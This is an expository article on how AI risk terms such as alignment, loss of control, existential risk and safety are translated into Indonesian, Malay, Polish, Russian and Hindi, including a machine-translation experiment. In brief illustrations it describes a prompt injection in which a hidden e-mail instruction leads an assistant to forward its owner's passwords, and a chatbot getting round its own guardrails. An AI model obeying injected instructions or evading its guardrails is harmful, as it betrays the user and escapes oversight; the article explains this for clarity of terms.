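# How AI risk concepts are translated and received outside English-speaking publics

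## The English terms and what happens when a term is translated

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) use a small set of English terms: alignment, control, loss of control, existential risk, AI safety and AI security. Researchers writing in English gave most of these terms their present meaning after 2000, and governments now use them in reports and codes of practice. Most of the people whom AI will affect do not discuss it in English. If they encounter these ideas, it is in words a translator chose, and that choice affects what they are asked in surveys and what their governments think they are signing.

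Many of those people live in the Global South, a loose name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The label does not fit geography well, since India and China lie wholly north of the equator and Australia is excluded. The countries it covers also differ in their experience of AI. China builds advanced models, while many others build none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit in Britain, puts AI use above half the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In a foreword to the review, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes of "India and the Global South", which leaves it unclear whether India belongs.

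### What specialists mean by the terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values that people intend it to have. Suppose a video app is meant to please its viewers, but its makers trained it to maximise minutes watched. If it keeps a schoolboy up until three in the morning, it is misaligned. That judgement depends on whose intentions count, though. Bengio and colleagues allow for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and the app's owner may be happy with how long people watch.

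Control is people's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system, whatever its goals. The schoolboy's mother has control if she can take the tablet away, even though the app is misaligned. Conversely, a well-aligned system that nobody could switch off would do what people wanted for as long as it stayed aligned.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In ordinary English, a driver who skids on ice and then straightens out has lost control and regained it. Bengio and colleagues use the term for a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets this beside the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires only that people can no longer reliably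 steer, change or switch off a model, whether or not they could regain that ability. One AI policy practitioner told the interviewers for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) that the term remains "poorly defined to date". A chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails technically counts as loss of control.

"Loss of control" is hard to translate partly because few writers on the subject define control first. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize this in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition shifts attention from the machine to the people. For example, a farmer who commands his fields well and has a great harvest will still go hungry if he cannot cook. By this definition, a society can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI has disrupted something the society depended on.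 A translator who renders "control" with a verb for commanding or steering has chosen a different definition from theirs, probably without knowing that the meaning is disputed.

AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, and AI security means protecting AI systems, or a state, from deliberate attack or misuse. If a chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose for a child's medicine, that is a safety failure. If a thief hides an instruction in an e-mail and the AI assistant reading it forwards the owner's passwords, that is a security failure. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) distinguishes safety, which keeps a system from damaging its surroundings, from security, which protects the system from hostile surroundings.

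Usage does not follow that distinction. Bengio and colleagues count malicious misuse under safety and keep security for technical interference, such as cyberattacks and leaks of source code. Using a properly working chatbot to write fraudulent letters is therefore a safety problem in their glossary but a security problem in other people's. In a language with one word for both, a translator can mark the difference only by adding words.

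### From "control problem" to "alignment"

Before "alignment" spread, the common name for the central difficulty was the "control problem". The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell still used "the problem of control" in a subtitle in 2019. Russell also seems to have started the change to "alignment". In *When was the term AI alignment coined?*, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI risk organisation in the United States, recalls Russell suggesting the word to the institute in 2014. Russell's phrase was "value alignment", but the institute dropped "value" because it did not want people to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem.

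The terms "AI safety", "AI control" and "AI alignment" overlapped for some years. The title of Christiano (2016), *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*, contrasts the three. In *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, a researcher recalls switching from the term "AI control" to "AI alignment" in 2017 and proposing the new name as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem. Some people in the field also disliked the term "control problem" because it suggested a machine already fighting its makers.

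English synonyms need not remain synonyms in translation. "Control problem" locates the difficulty in what people can do to the machine, while "alignment" locates it in what the machine is like. A translator working from a 2014 text could therefore give readers quite a different picture of much the same worry than one working from a 2020 text. The newer term, "alignment", had not spread far even in English when someone asked on the forum LessWrong, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?* The questioner had seen the preference only among people working on existential risk who came from one online community.

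### The quarrel over "safety"

English speakers disagree about how many kinds of harm "AI safety" covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that researchers often endorse a broad definition, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but then talk and organise themselves as if the term covered only catastrophes caused by future systems. Work on biased algorithms, privacy or misinformation is then treated as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for taking the broad definition seriously, largely because a field's boundaries affect who gets funding and which experts politicians listen to.

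*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) also warns that if AI safety sounds like a field about the end of humanity, people who doubt that prospect may resist safety measures of every kind. In *Alignment and safety part one*, a long-time member of the existential risk community makes the opposite complaint, describing the adoption of "AI safety" around 2015 as an effort to win legitimacy by stretching the term to include things like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. On this account, that is partly why "alignment" became the more specific label.

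Khlaaf objects to both usages on engineering grounds. A system that does exactly what its makers intend can still hurt somebody, so alignment cannot substitute for safety. In Khlaaf's example, the makers of a self-driving car require it to get into the proper lane for a turn, but it could do that every time and still be dangerous. A separate safety requirement forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or swerve beyond a set limit.

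The scope of "safety" changes even in official usage. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues left these out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, but kept the title. Translators therefore have no single true scope to match. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that questions of power and legitimacy (who has the right to decide about AI) mostly fall outside even the broad definition, because they are not questions about reducing harm.

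### Existential risk is wider than extinction

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. People tend to miss the second part of this definition. Such damage is like a life sentence at the age of twenty. The prisoner is alive, but he has lost most of what he might have done with his life, as he would have if he had died.

Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk in a 2002 paper. Beard and Torres (2024) quote his definition in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, under which the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition, which appears in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, is a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm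 potential". In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts the possible catastrophes into extinction and two outcomes in which people are still alive: a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and a dystopia in which civilisation survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible form.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers defining existential catastrophe as extinction but rejects that definition. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction must be premature to count as a catastrophe.

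The word "potential" also causes difficulties. Beard and Torres trace Bostrom's definition to two philosophical commitments: a form of utilitarianism on which more happy lives make a better universe, and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Bostrom's first classification shows this influence. It includes both "bangs", or sudden extinction, and "crunches", in which human life goes on but can never develop into something posthuman, an outcome many people would not regard as a disaster.

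*Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus* makes a related complaint about the English term. Ordinary readers take "existential" to mean only a threat to existence, while the technical sense also includes losses that matter greatly on some moral views and little on others. The post recommends discussing extinction separately. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues has no entry for "existential risk", and some US experts define the term by a number. Translating the phrase as "risk of extinction" is a defensible choice that makes it clearer but leaves out part of the technical definition.

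### Four ways to carry a term across

The simplest option is to keep the English word, as when a German writer leaves "alignment" in a German sentence. The loanword is accurate, since specialists know at once which debate the writer means, but readers who don't know English learn nothing from it. It also sounds cool and technical, which can make the danger look like someone else's concern. A loanword can mislead readers whose language already has a similar word. French *contrôle* often means a check or an inspection, as in the *contrôle technique* ("technical check"), France's compulsory regular car inspection. A French reader may therefore take "control" to mean that an AI system has passed an inspection, which is a much weaker claim than that it is under control.

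A calque copies the parts of the foreign term, or its literal image, in native words. It feels familiar and keeps a visible link to the original, but the reader may understand every part without understanding the term. "Alignment" suggests things in a straight line, and English speakers also use it for car wheels, margins of text and states that join a bloc. A translator who copies this image may bring in any of these meanings. Calques also pick up unintended tones. Friedrich Nietzsche's *Übermensch* (literally "over-human"), from a German book of 1883, became "superman" in English, a word that George Bernard Shaw used in the title of a 1903 play and that later became the name of a comic-book hero. When Walter Kaufmann retranslated Nietzsche in 1954, he wrote "overman" instead.

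A translator who coins a term builds it from the language's own roots. In 1955 IBM's French branch wanted a name for its new machines, and Jacques Perret, a professor of Latin, wrote a letter proposing *ordinateur*, from an old word for one who puts things in order. The name caught on. A coinage can be very accurate because it has no other meaning, but for the same reason people have to be taught it, and until then it may sound bookish or faintly comic. An English example is "AI notkilleveryoneism", a half-joking name for work on preventing AI from deliberately killing everyone. Any English speaker can work out what it means, but it is too informal for a treaty.

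The remaining option is to paraphrase, explaining the concept instead of using a single term. The researcher in *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* usually does this even in English, and speaks of "figuring out how to build an AI that won't deliberately kill us". A paraphrase is the easiest option to understand, but it commits the writer to one reading (this one leaves out a permanent dystopia) and sets an emotional tone, which here is strong. It is also hard to search for, and readers of two newspapers that paraphrase "alignment" differently may not realize that both are writing about the same thing. Using a loanword and paraphrasing it at first mention avoids the worst of these problems, but makes the sentence clumsy.

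### Who settles a term

Language academies and state terminology bodies have formal authority over terms, but their influence is limited. In June 2003 the French government's official gazette published *courriel*, a blend of the words for "mail" and "electronic", as the French term for e-mail. Civil servants had to use it, but many other people kept writing "mail".

Journalists are usually the first to translate a term. They work to deadlines and write for readers who will not look anything up, so they often choose a vivid translation over an exact one, and later writers tend to copy what is already in print. Wikipedia editors have to give an article one title and open it with a definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the English article on AI safety, which begins with harmful consequences in general and then says the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. An editor who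 translates only the first part will give readers the broad sense of the term.

Companies influence which terms people use because their products and policies repeat them to a large audience. Chin and colleagues note that xAI, an American developer, and NAVER, a South Korean one, both use "loss of control" as a category of risk in their safety policies. Machine translation is the least deliberate influence and may become the largest. Translation systems are trained on existing text, where "alignment" appears far more often in its ordinary senses than in its technical one, so they can easily choose the word used for aligning wheels or margins, or translate the term inconsistently within a document. If people publish these translations, later systems can be trained on them.

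International bodies can help countries agree on an English definition, but each country still has to find its own word for the term. This is true even of China, India, Indonesia and Kenya, which all nominated experts to the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues.

For any language, it helps to ask separately whether a word exists, whether people use it, and whether they understand it as English specialists do. A glossary can answer the first question, but *courriel* shows why that isn't enough. Evidence of use has to come from dated texts by people who were not compiling a word list. Understanding is the hardest to establish, since people can misunderstand a familiar word without it being obvious, as happens with "existential" among English speakers. Testing it takes interviews or careful surveys, with checks such as back-translation (translating a text back into its original language)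 and measurement invariance (whether a question measures the same thing in every group). Conversely, someone who has never heard any word for "loss of control" may still have a clear opinion about machines that nobody can stop.

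## "Alignment" in Indonesian, Malay and other languages

Indonesian and Malay, the national language of Malaysia and Brunei, are so similar that someone who reads one can understand much of a newspaper in the other. Both use the Latin alphabet and form nouns by adding a prefix and suffix to a root, so *aman* ("safe" or "secure") becomes *keamanan* ("safety" or "security"). Writers can make a technical term from almost any ordinary root this way, but the term keeps the root's ordinary meaning.

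### Tuning and lining up

Indonesian has two obvious candidates for "alignment". *Penyelarasan* ("bringing into tune") comes from *laras*, the pitch of a note or the tuning of a gamelan, the traditional bronze orchestra. *Penjajaran* ("putting in a row") comes from *jajar*, a row, and suits things like chairs or columns of figures. The English word can mean either making things agree or lining them up, but AI specialists use it in the first sense, so *penyelarasan* is the closer translation by dictionary meaning.

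Published texts also mostly use *penyelarasan*. Among dated texts, the closest use to the AI sense is in *Panduan untuk pengembangan sistem AI yang aman* (2024), the Indonesian version of guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued with agencies in other countries. It advises AI developers to consider how well they can *menyelaraskan* (the verb form), interpret and explain a model's outputs. Indonesian Wikipedia also uses *penyelarasan* for AI alignment. The only AI text found with *penjajaran* is a 2025 machine translation into Malay.

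*Penyelarasan* is an ambiguous translation of "alignment" because civil servants use it all the time for making plans and policies agree. *Strategi Nasional Kecerdasan Artifisial Indonesia* (2020), the plan for AI up to 2045 by the state technology agency BPPT, uses the related verb *menyelaraskan* for fitting the country's AI missions to the national interest. In InfoKomputer's *Cara Pemerintah Kembangkan Artificial Intelligence di Sektor Industri*, an industry ministry official wants to *menyelaraskan* that strategy and two industrial plans so that the documents agree. Malaysia's guidelines on AI in the public sector, *Garis Panduan GPAISA* (2025), have a heading on *penyelarasan* with policies and guidelines. An official who reads "*penyelarasan* AI" could reasonably take it to mean coordinating AI policy.

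BPPT's usage also specifies whose intentions count, which the English term leaves open. The strategy calls for AI development to be *selaras* ("in tune") with the national interest and to rest on ethical values drawn from Pancasila, the five founding principles of the Indonesian state. This differs from aligning a model with its users, which is what a developer in California might mean by the term.

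### Control, and an article that kept the old name

Indonesian Wikipedia's article on alignment has a title that means "AI control problem". The most likely explanation is that an editor translated the title from an English article written when that name was still in use. *AI control problem* (2020), an encyclopedia-style English article that a blogger reposted in November 2020, has the older name as its title and lists alignment among the approaches to the problem. English usage has since changed, but the Indonesian, Russian and Arabic Wikipedia articles kept the older name. An Indonesian who looks up alignment therefore reads first about controlling a machine and sees the term *penyelarasan* only further down.

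Indonesian has both *kendali* ("reins") and the loanword *kontrol* for "control". *Kontrol* can also mean a check, such as a medical check-up. NCSC's Indonesian text uses both words in one sentence, telling organisations to put suitable *kontrol* (the safeguards they install) on data that might go to services outside their *kendali* (their power over what happens). The Malay version of the same guidelines, NCSC's *Garis panduan bagi pembangunan sistem AI teguh* (2024), uses *kawalan* ("guarding") for both.

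*Kendali* is the better match for control over an AI system because it also means "reins", which a rider uses to steer and stop. It is less clear whether Indonesians have a settled phrase for loss of control over AI. Searches turned up no dated Indonesian text that uses one.

### One word or two for safety and security

The English guidelines call cyber security a necessary precondition for, among other things, the safety of AI systems. NCSC's Indonesian version keeps the distinction by using *keamanan siber* for "cyber security" and *keselamatan* for "safety". The Malay version uses *keselamatan siber* and *keselamatan*, so Malaysians read that cyber safety is needed for safety. A later Malay heading, *Mengapa keselamatan AI berbeza?*, is supposed to mean "Why is AI security different?" but could equally mean "Why is AI safety different?" America's National Security Agency becomes *Agensi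 Keselamatan Kebangsaan*, which could also mean "National Safety Agency".

Malay writers can avoid this confusion. For the adjective "secure", NCSC's translators chose *teguh* ("firm" or "sturdy"), which readers are unlikely to confuse with "safe". *Garis Panduan GPAISA* adds the English words "Data Privacy and Security" after *Privasi dan Keselamatan Data*, which helps readers who know English.

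Indonesian can separate safety from security, but only in the nouns. *Keselamatan* suggests coming through something unharmed, such as a car crash, while *keamanan* is the kind of protection a guard provides. The adjective *aman* covers both, so *sistem AI yang aman* in the title of the Indonesian guidelines can mean either "safe AI systems" or "secure AI systems".

Indonesian officials do not always distinguish *keselamatan* (safety) from *keamanan* (security). BPPT's strategy has a requirement headed *Kekokohan dan Keamanan Teknis* ("technical robustness and security"), which covers both safety and security: preventing accidental harm, protecting against people who would exploit a weakness, and having a backup plan. The list closely resembles one in the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, where the corresponding heading uses "safety". The strategy later describes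 AI as *aman* if people can test it and use it without a threat to their *keselamatan*. An Indonesian delegate who hears "AI safety" at a summit could therefore translate it with either noun, and a colleague in another ministry could take *keamanan AI* to mean protection against hackers.

### Two names for AI, and no settled one for existential risk

Indonesian has two terms for AI. *Kecerdasan buatan* ("made intelligence") uses a native adjective also found on "made in Indonesia" labels. *Kecerdasan artifisial* ("artificial intelligence") borrows the foreign adjective. When BPPT's head spoke to reporters in March 2020 about the coming AI strategy, InfoKomputer's *Strategi Pemerintah Kembangkan Teknologi Artificial Intelligence* (2020) described it as a plan for mastering *kecerdasan buatan*. The book BPPT published that December uses *kecerdasan artifisial* throughout.

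The government has mostly kept the loanword in *kecerdasan artifisial*. The term appears in the title of a newer white paper, as recorded in OECD's *Konsultasi Publik Buku Putih Peta Jalan Kecerdasan Artifisial Nasional* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI policies. Budiman (2026), in *Urgensi Pengaturan Peta Jalan Artificial Intelligence di Indonesia*, a briefing for members of parliament, uses it in the text but uses English in the title. Outside government, *kecerdasan buatan* is common, and NCSC's translators preferred it. Students also mix the languages. Ashshidqi (2019), in *Proyeksi Dampak Teknologi Artificial General Intelligence dan Tanggung Jawab Ilmuwan*, a thesis on the impact of human-level AI and the responsibility of scientists, left "Artificial General Intelligence" in English but headed a chapter *Kecerdasan Buatan*. A search for only one of these terms will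 miss many Indonesian documents.

The ethics and policy chapter of BPPT's strategy covers concerns about privacy, discrimination, the environment and legal liability, but does not mention existential risk. It calls for human control in three forms, which keep their English names. People may intervene in each decision a system makes ("human-in-the-loop"), intervene during its design and then monitor it ("human-on-the-loop"), or oversee everything it does and decide when to use it at all ("human-in-command"). The chapter does not consider a system that people would be unable to stop.

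Later plans are similar. A task force of 443 people from government, universities, business, civil society and the media drafted a white paper on a national AI roadmap, which the communications ministry launched in August 2025, according to GovInsider's *Indonesia unveils national AI roadmap*. OECD's *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) lists ethics, talent, infrastructure and research among the priorities for 2025–2029. Nezar Patria, the deputy minister in charge, does discuss risk, and describes the roadmap as a response to AI's social and economic effects in *Indonesia drafts AI roadmap to address risks, boost competitiveness*, by the national news agency ANTARA. Another ANTARA report lists the principles as accountability, transparency and copyright protection. A researcher quoted by Universitas Gadjah Mada found the white paper broader than earlier policy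 because it also treats AI as a social and cultural matter. This broad idea of harm directs attention away from extinction.

The English-language press in Malaysia and Indonesia has covered the idea that AI could cause human extinction. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on this danger, which hundreds of researchers and executives signed. Malay Mail (2023) ran an opinion piece about it within a week. Later that month, *Will AI really destroy humanity?* (Boyle, 2023), an article from the French agency AFP that ran in Jakarta, went through the disaster scenarios. The Indonesian news site VIVA also covered the statement, in *Artificial Intelligence Could Cause Human Extinction*, but misquoted it. The original refers to "the risk of extinction from AI", while VIVA's quotation has "the risk of AI extinction", which sounds as if AI itself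 might go extinct. The quotation may have been translated into another language and back.

All three articles are in English, and the obvious Indonesian rendering, *risiko eksistensial* ("existential risk"), did not turn up in any dated Indonesian text. This is weak evidence that Indonesians don't discuss the subject, because journalists can cover it without the term. VIVA's story, for example, links to an Indonesian headline about whether AI will really *mengancam manusia* ("threaten humans"). The term's absence does suggest that the technical concept, which also covers permanent damage short of extinction, has not spread far. The people who coined the vocabulary have not done much to promote it in Indonesian or Malay either. Rose (2022), who worked for the American funder Open Philanthropy, kept a list of translated texts on AI risk and related subjects. It had columns for 15 languages,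 including Norwegian and Serbian, but none for Indonesian or Malay, though Rose warned that the list was very incomplete.

### Seventeen languages for $45

Human translators are slow and expensive, which makes language models an attractive alternative. In 2025 a Dutch-speaking enthusiast tried using Claude Sonnet 4, which the American company Anthropic had released that May, to translate "Keep the Future Human", an essay that argues against building AI that can broadly replace people. They chose 17 languages, roughly by whether the speakers' countries had a role in the semiconductor supply chain, sat on the UN Security Council or were among NATO's biggest military spenders. The list included Latvian but not Indonesian, Hindi or Swahili.

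A short program used Claude to translate the essay chapter by chapter and to compile a glossary of important terms with their translations. The experimenter adjusted the instructions slightly after seeing the Dutch output, hoping to improve the other languages too, and then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to critique every translation. The critiques always included some objection but described the translations as mostly fine. The exercise cost about $45, including the programming, or less than $3 a language.

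The glossaries are the most useful part. Claude's word for "alignment" usually matched the one in that language's Wikipedia, where there was an article. Claude may have learned the word there, or Claude and the editors may both have picked the common one. Eight of the languages had no article. Claude kept the English word in Dutch and German. In Danish it alternated between "alignment" and a Danish term, which could make readers think the essay was about two different things. For Malay it chose *penjajaran*, the word for putting things in a row, although Indonesian Wikipedia used *penyelarasan*. The experimenter suspected that *penjajaran* was too literal but could not rule out a difference between the two languages. The suspicion seems right, since Malaysian officials use *penyelarasan* for bringing things into agreement.

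Three friends read the translations into their own languages. The Polish reader thought the result pretty good overall. The French reader found the content intact but the prose soulless, and would probably have recognised it as a machine's work in a blind test. The Greek reader found the literal meaning accurate, but said Claude had translated idioms word for word in a way no Greek would write. The experimenter found the Dutch fine but clunky.

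One of the Polish reader's complaints was about something more serious than style. The essay argues that humanity should close the gates *to* AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can). The Polish text translated this as closing the gates "before" AGI in one place and "for" AGI in another. A reader could take "before" as a deadline, when the essay's point is that nobody should go through the gates.

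Some translations also stopped partway. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the same passage takes more tokens in some languages than in others. The experimenter had capped each chapter at about 16,000 tokens, so chapters in languages that need more tokens reached the limit and lost their endings. A higher limit would solve this, but someone has to notice the missing text first, and of the 17 languages, the experimenter was fluent only in Dutch and could partly read one other, Spanish.

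### Four Polish words and two Russian ones

"Alignment" is notoriously hard to put into Polish. Polish members of effective altruism, a movement that does much of the worrying about AI, had a long argument about it in their online chat group. At least four words are in play:

| Polish word | Literal meaning | Who chose it for "alignment" |
|---|---|---|
| *wyrównanie* | levelling, evening out | Claude Sonnet 4 |
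| *dostosowywanie* | adapting, fitting to a purpose | the effective altruists, after their argument |
| *wychowywanie* | bringing up a child | a Polish government document |
| *zgodność* | conformity, consistency | Polish Wikipedia |

*Wyrównanie* is probably the worst of these. Poles use it for flattening a surface, settling accounts and, in *wyrównanie szans*, equalizing opportunities. A reader who saw it unexplained might think the aim was to make machines equal to people, which is close to what the essay warns against.

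*Dostosowywanie* describes the machine as a product that somebody keeps adjusting until it suits its purpose. The word is clear and modest, and it doesn't suggest that the product might have aims of its own. Claude listed it as second choice in the glossary but never used it in the translation.

*Wychowywanie* likens the machine to a child whose character adults form over many years. This is closer than levelling to how developers train a model's behaviour, and it allows that the upbringing may fail. The comparison is also awkward, because parents expect a child to grow up and stop obeying them, and most people think this is right.

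The Polish word *zgodność* means "conformity" in the declaration that manufacturers sign before selling electrical appliances in the European Union. It describes a state that an inspector could check, but not how to reach it. It also usefully raises the question of what an AI system is supposed to conform to.

The information about the chat group's choice and the government document comes from one Polish speaker, who gives no title or date for the document. This account cannot show how common any of the four words is.

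In Russian, Claude chose выравнивание (*vyravnivanie*, "levelling"), which is related to the bad Polish word. Russian Wikipedia uses согласование (*soglasovanie*, "bringing into agreement"), which is also the Russian term for getting a document approved by every department that has to sign it off. The word suggests two sides coming to terms, so it implies a more active role for the machine than "alignment" does, but it at least conveys agreement. When the same model worked on the same essay in Latvian, it chose a word in this second family, *saskaņošana* ("harmonising"). No dated Russian text by a human author turned up for either Russian word.

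### When the letters carry the argument

The essay uses AGI, usually short for "artificial general intelligence", to stand also for autonomy, generality and intelligence. It argues that the danger lies in systems with a high degree of all three. For English readers, the abbreviation both summarizes the argument and makes it easier to remember.

French readers also get A-G-I, from *autonomie*, *généralité* and *intelligence*. In Dutch, the natural phrase for generality is *algemene toepasbaarheid* ("general applicability"), which makes A-A-I. Polish uses *ogólność* ("generality") and gets A-O-I, which the Polish reader found weird because nothing connected it to the English abbreviation. The Chinese terms, 自主性 (*zìzhǔxìng*, "autonomy"), 通用性 (*tōngyòngxìng*, "general usability") and 智能 (*zhìnéng*, "intelligence"), have no initial letters to match. When the experimenter asked Claude and GPT-4o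 for a Dutch version of the accompanying diagram, both kept the G by using *Generaliteit*, which is unnatural in Dutch.

A human translator would have had the same problem, and would probably have printed the English words beside the translated ones or dropped the wordplay. Claude mostly kept "AGI" because it is widely known, but spelled it out with words that did not fit.

### Better models and better word lists

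The experiment is good evidence that in 2025 a hobbyist could get a readable draft of a long essay in many languages for the price of a meal out, but poor evidence about the quality of the translations. The experimenter had put little effort into the instructions, only GPT-4o checked 13 of the languages, and it approved nearly everything. No reader had to explain what "alignment" meant. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the stiff style that the French and Greek readers disliked may be out of date. Nobody seems to have published the same test with a model from late 2026. A better model would not necessarily translate "alignment" better, since fluent Poles who knew the subject well couldn't easily agree on a word for it.

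Official translations contain the same kind of mistake. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in the text (the prompt) that a language model reads. The computer security guidelines from the NCSC and other leading security agencies call this *injeksi cepat* in Indonesian and *suntikan pantas* in Malay. Both mean "quick injection", because the translator, human or machine, took "prompt" for the adjective. The Malay version also turns "threats to secure AI" into *ancaman untuk menawan AI*, or "threats to capture AI". A Malaysian engineer would need the English original to make sense of the guidelines.

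The largest test of machine translation for AI terms, *Towards Global AI Inclusivity* (Liu, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2024), is slightly older than the 17-language experiment. It compared how Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Google Translate translated English terms into Arabic, Chinese, French, Japanese and Russian. All three systems gave the same translation for only about 15% of terms in every language except Chinese, and two of the three agreed about 40% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the confusion, because two good synonyms count as a disagreement, but some translations were wrong. Google Translate, for example, turned "explain-away effect" into 解释效应 (*jiěshì xiàoyìng*, "explanation effect"), losing the "away".

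Liu and colleagues therefore made a glossary with human help. They took about 5,000 terms, mostly from 879 prize-winning AI papers, and hired people online who said they knew AI and were fluent in both languages, and who did well on a test of ten terms. Ten people translated each term, and GPT-4o picked the best version. When other workers compared a sample with an earlier glossary of some 250 terms, they clearly preferred the new one. The translations cost only about $1,000 in all, so workers may have spent little time on each.

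Both people and translation systems can use the glossary. Liu and colleagues tried three ways of getting a translation system to follow it without retraining the system. Scores rose consistently when they gave a language model the draft translation and the approved terms and asked it to revise. An AI safety group could do the same with a few dozen terms, if its members first settled arguments like the Polish one. However, the glossary's terms come from technical papers, and a word list for computer scientists may not help anyone translate a treaty. It also leaves out Indonesian and Malay, and no human-made glossary of AI safety terms turned up for either.

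## AI risk terms in Hindi and India's public debate

More than half a billion Indians speak Hindi as their first language. A Hindi writer who needs a word for something new can build it from Sanskrit, which is to Hindi roughly what Latin is to French, or take the English word and spell it in Devanagari, Hindi's script. A summit, for example, can be called a शिखर सम्मेलन (*śikhar sammelan*, "peak gathering") or a समिट (*samiṭ*). Vikaspedia, a government information site, uses both words in one sentence of its Hindi page on the seven working groups of the AI summit India hosted in February 2026.

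The Sanskrit word sounds official because Hindi speakers meet such words in school textbooks and on government forms, and few would use them with a friend. The English word suggests a city, an office job and perhaps a school that taught in English. Even people who know little English often find it easier than the Sanskrit word, because they hear it every day. But they never hear a word like "alignment", so the Devanagari spelling shows only how to pronounce it, while a Sanskrit coinage at least has parts they may recognise.

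Hindi readers may not recognise Sanskrit words. The New Delhi AI Impact Summit's declaration opens with a Sanskrit motto, and the Hindi version, Vikaspedia's *नई दिल्ली एआई इम्पैक्ट समिट घोषणा*, follows it with plainer Hindi in brackets: सबका कल्याण, सबकी खुशी (*sabkā kalyāṇ, sabkī khuśī*, "everyone's welfare, everyone's happiness").

The choice is also political. India's constitution asks the government to draw new Hindi vocabulary primarily from Sanskrit. Urdu is close enough to Hindi that speakers of the two can chat easily, but it takes its learned words from Arabic and Persian. An Urdu summary of the AI Impact Summit's outcome from India's Ministry of External Affairs, *اے آئی امپیکٹ سمٹ 2026 کا اختتام* (2026), uses مصنوعی ذہانت (*masnūī zahānat*, "artificial intelligence") for AI. Everyday Hindi also has many Persian and Arabic words, such as खतरा (*khatrā*, "danger"), and these are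 often the words most people understand.

### The commission that coins words

The education ministry's Commission for Scientific and Technical Terminology standardizes technical terms. Its *Preparation of English-Hindi and Hindi-English Technical Glossaries/Dictionaries* explains that this work is needed because different states otherwise use different equivalents for the same thing.

Choosing Hindi equivalents for scientific terms is difficult. The National's *India struggles to find Hindi words for English science terms* describes how the botanist K Bijay Kumar, a chairman of the Commission, looked for a Hindi word for "reticulum", a network inside living cells. He suggested *jaalika*, which evokes the honeycombed lattices in windows, but was told it was absurd.

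An official named Poonia told Careers360 that the Commission for Scientific and Technical Terminology keeps some recent but popular terms as they are, and gave "Artificial Intelligence" as an example. Abbreviations may change script, so that "cm" becomes से.मी. (*se. mī.*). The cover pages of the Commission's *Glossary of Information Technology* (2005) use both Sanskrit-based and borrowed English words. The title is entirely Sanskrit-based, but the phrase below it, कंप्यूटरीकृत डाटाबेस (*kampyūṭarīkṛt ḍāṭābes*, "computerised database"), adds a Sanskrit ending to one English word and leaves the other as it is.

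Searches of the Commission for Scientific and Technical Terminology's glossaries turned up no entry for AI alignment, loss of control or existential risk. A computing glossary from 2005 may well have words for aligning text or for the control key, but nobody would have chosen them with AI risk in mind. Newer entries may be on the way, since the Commission's *Annual Report 2023-24* lists a glossary of AI and machine learning among its projects. Progress is slow, though, and experts were still revising the basic information technology glossary, in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, at a July 2026 workshop described by CSIR-SERC (2026), a government engineering laboratory.

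In May 2026 the Commission for Scientific and Technical Terminology (2026) announced an agreement with Bhashini, the government's machine translation service. If Bhashini adopts the terms the Commission coins, they will appear wherever its translations are used, and could soon spread without any journalist choosing them.

### Five terms in print

The textbook Hindi for AI is कृत्रिम बुद्धिमत्ता (*kṛtrim buddhimattā*, "artificial intelligence"). The term is common, and a wide search of newspapers would surely find it, but no dated example turned up in coverage of the summit or of the warnings discussed below. Government releases used other terms. On 8 February, a release on the summit's seven themes from the government's Press Information Bureau (2026) used कृत्रिम मेधा (*kṛtrim medhā*, "artificial intellect"). Eight days later, the Press Information Bureau's *इंडिया-AI इम्पैक्ट समिट 2026*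 (2026) used आर्टिफिशियल इंटेलिजेंस (*ārṭifiśiyal iṇṭelijens*), the English phrase in Devanagari. The two releases also use different Hindi for the summit's slogan of people, planet and progress.

Both releases add एआई (*eāī*), the names of the English letters spelled in Hindi, and writers then mostly use that term. Every Hindi noun is masculine or feminine, but the gender of AI is less settled. In a report on a researcher's warning, Jagran (2026), a large Hindi newspaper, makes AI masculine in the headline and feminine in the opening sentence.

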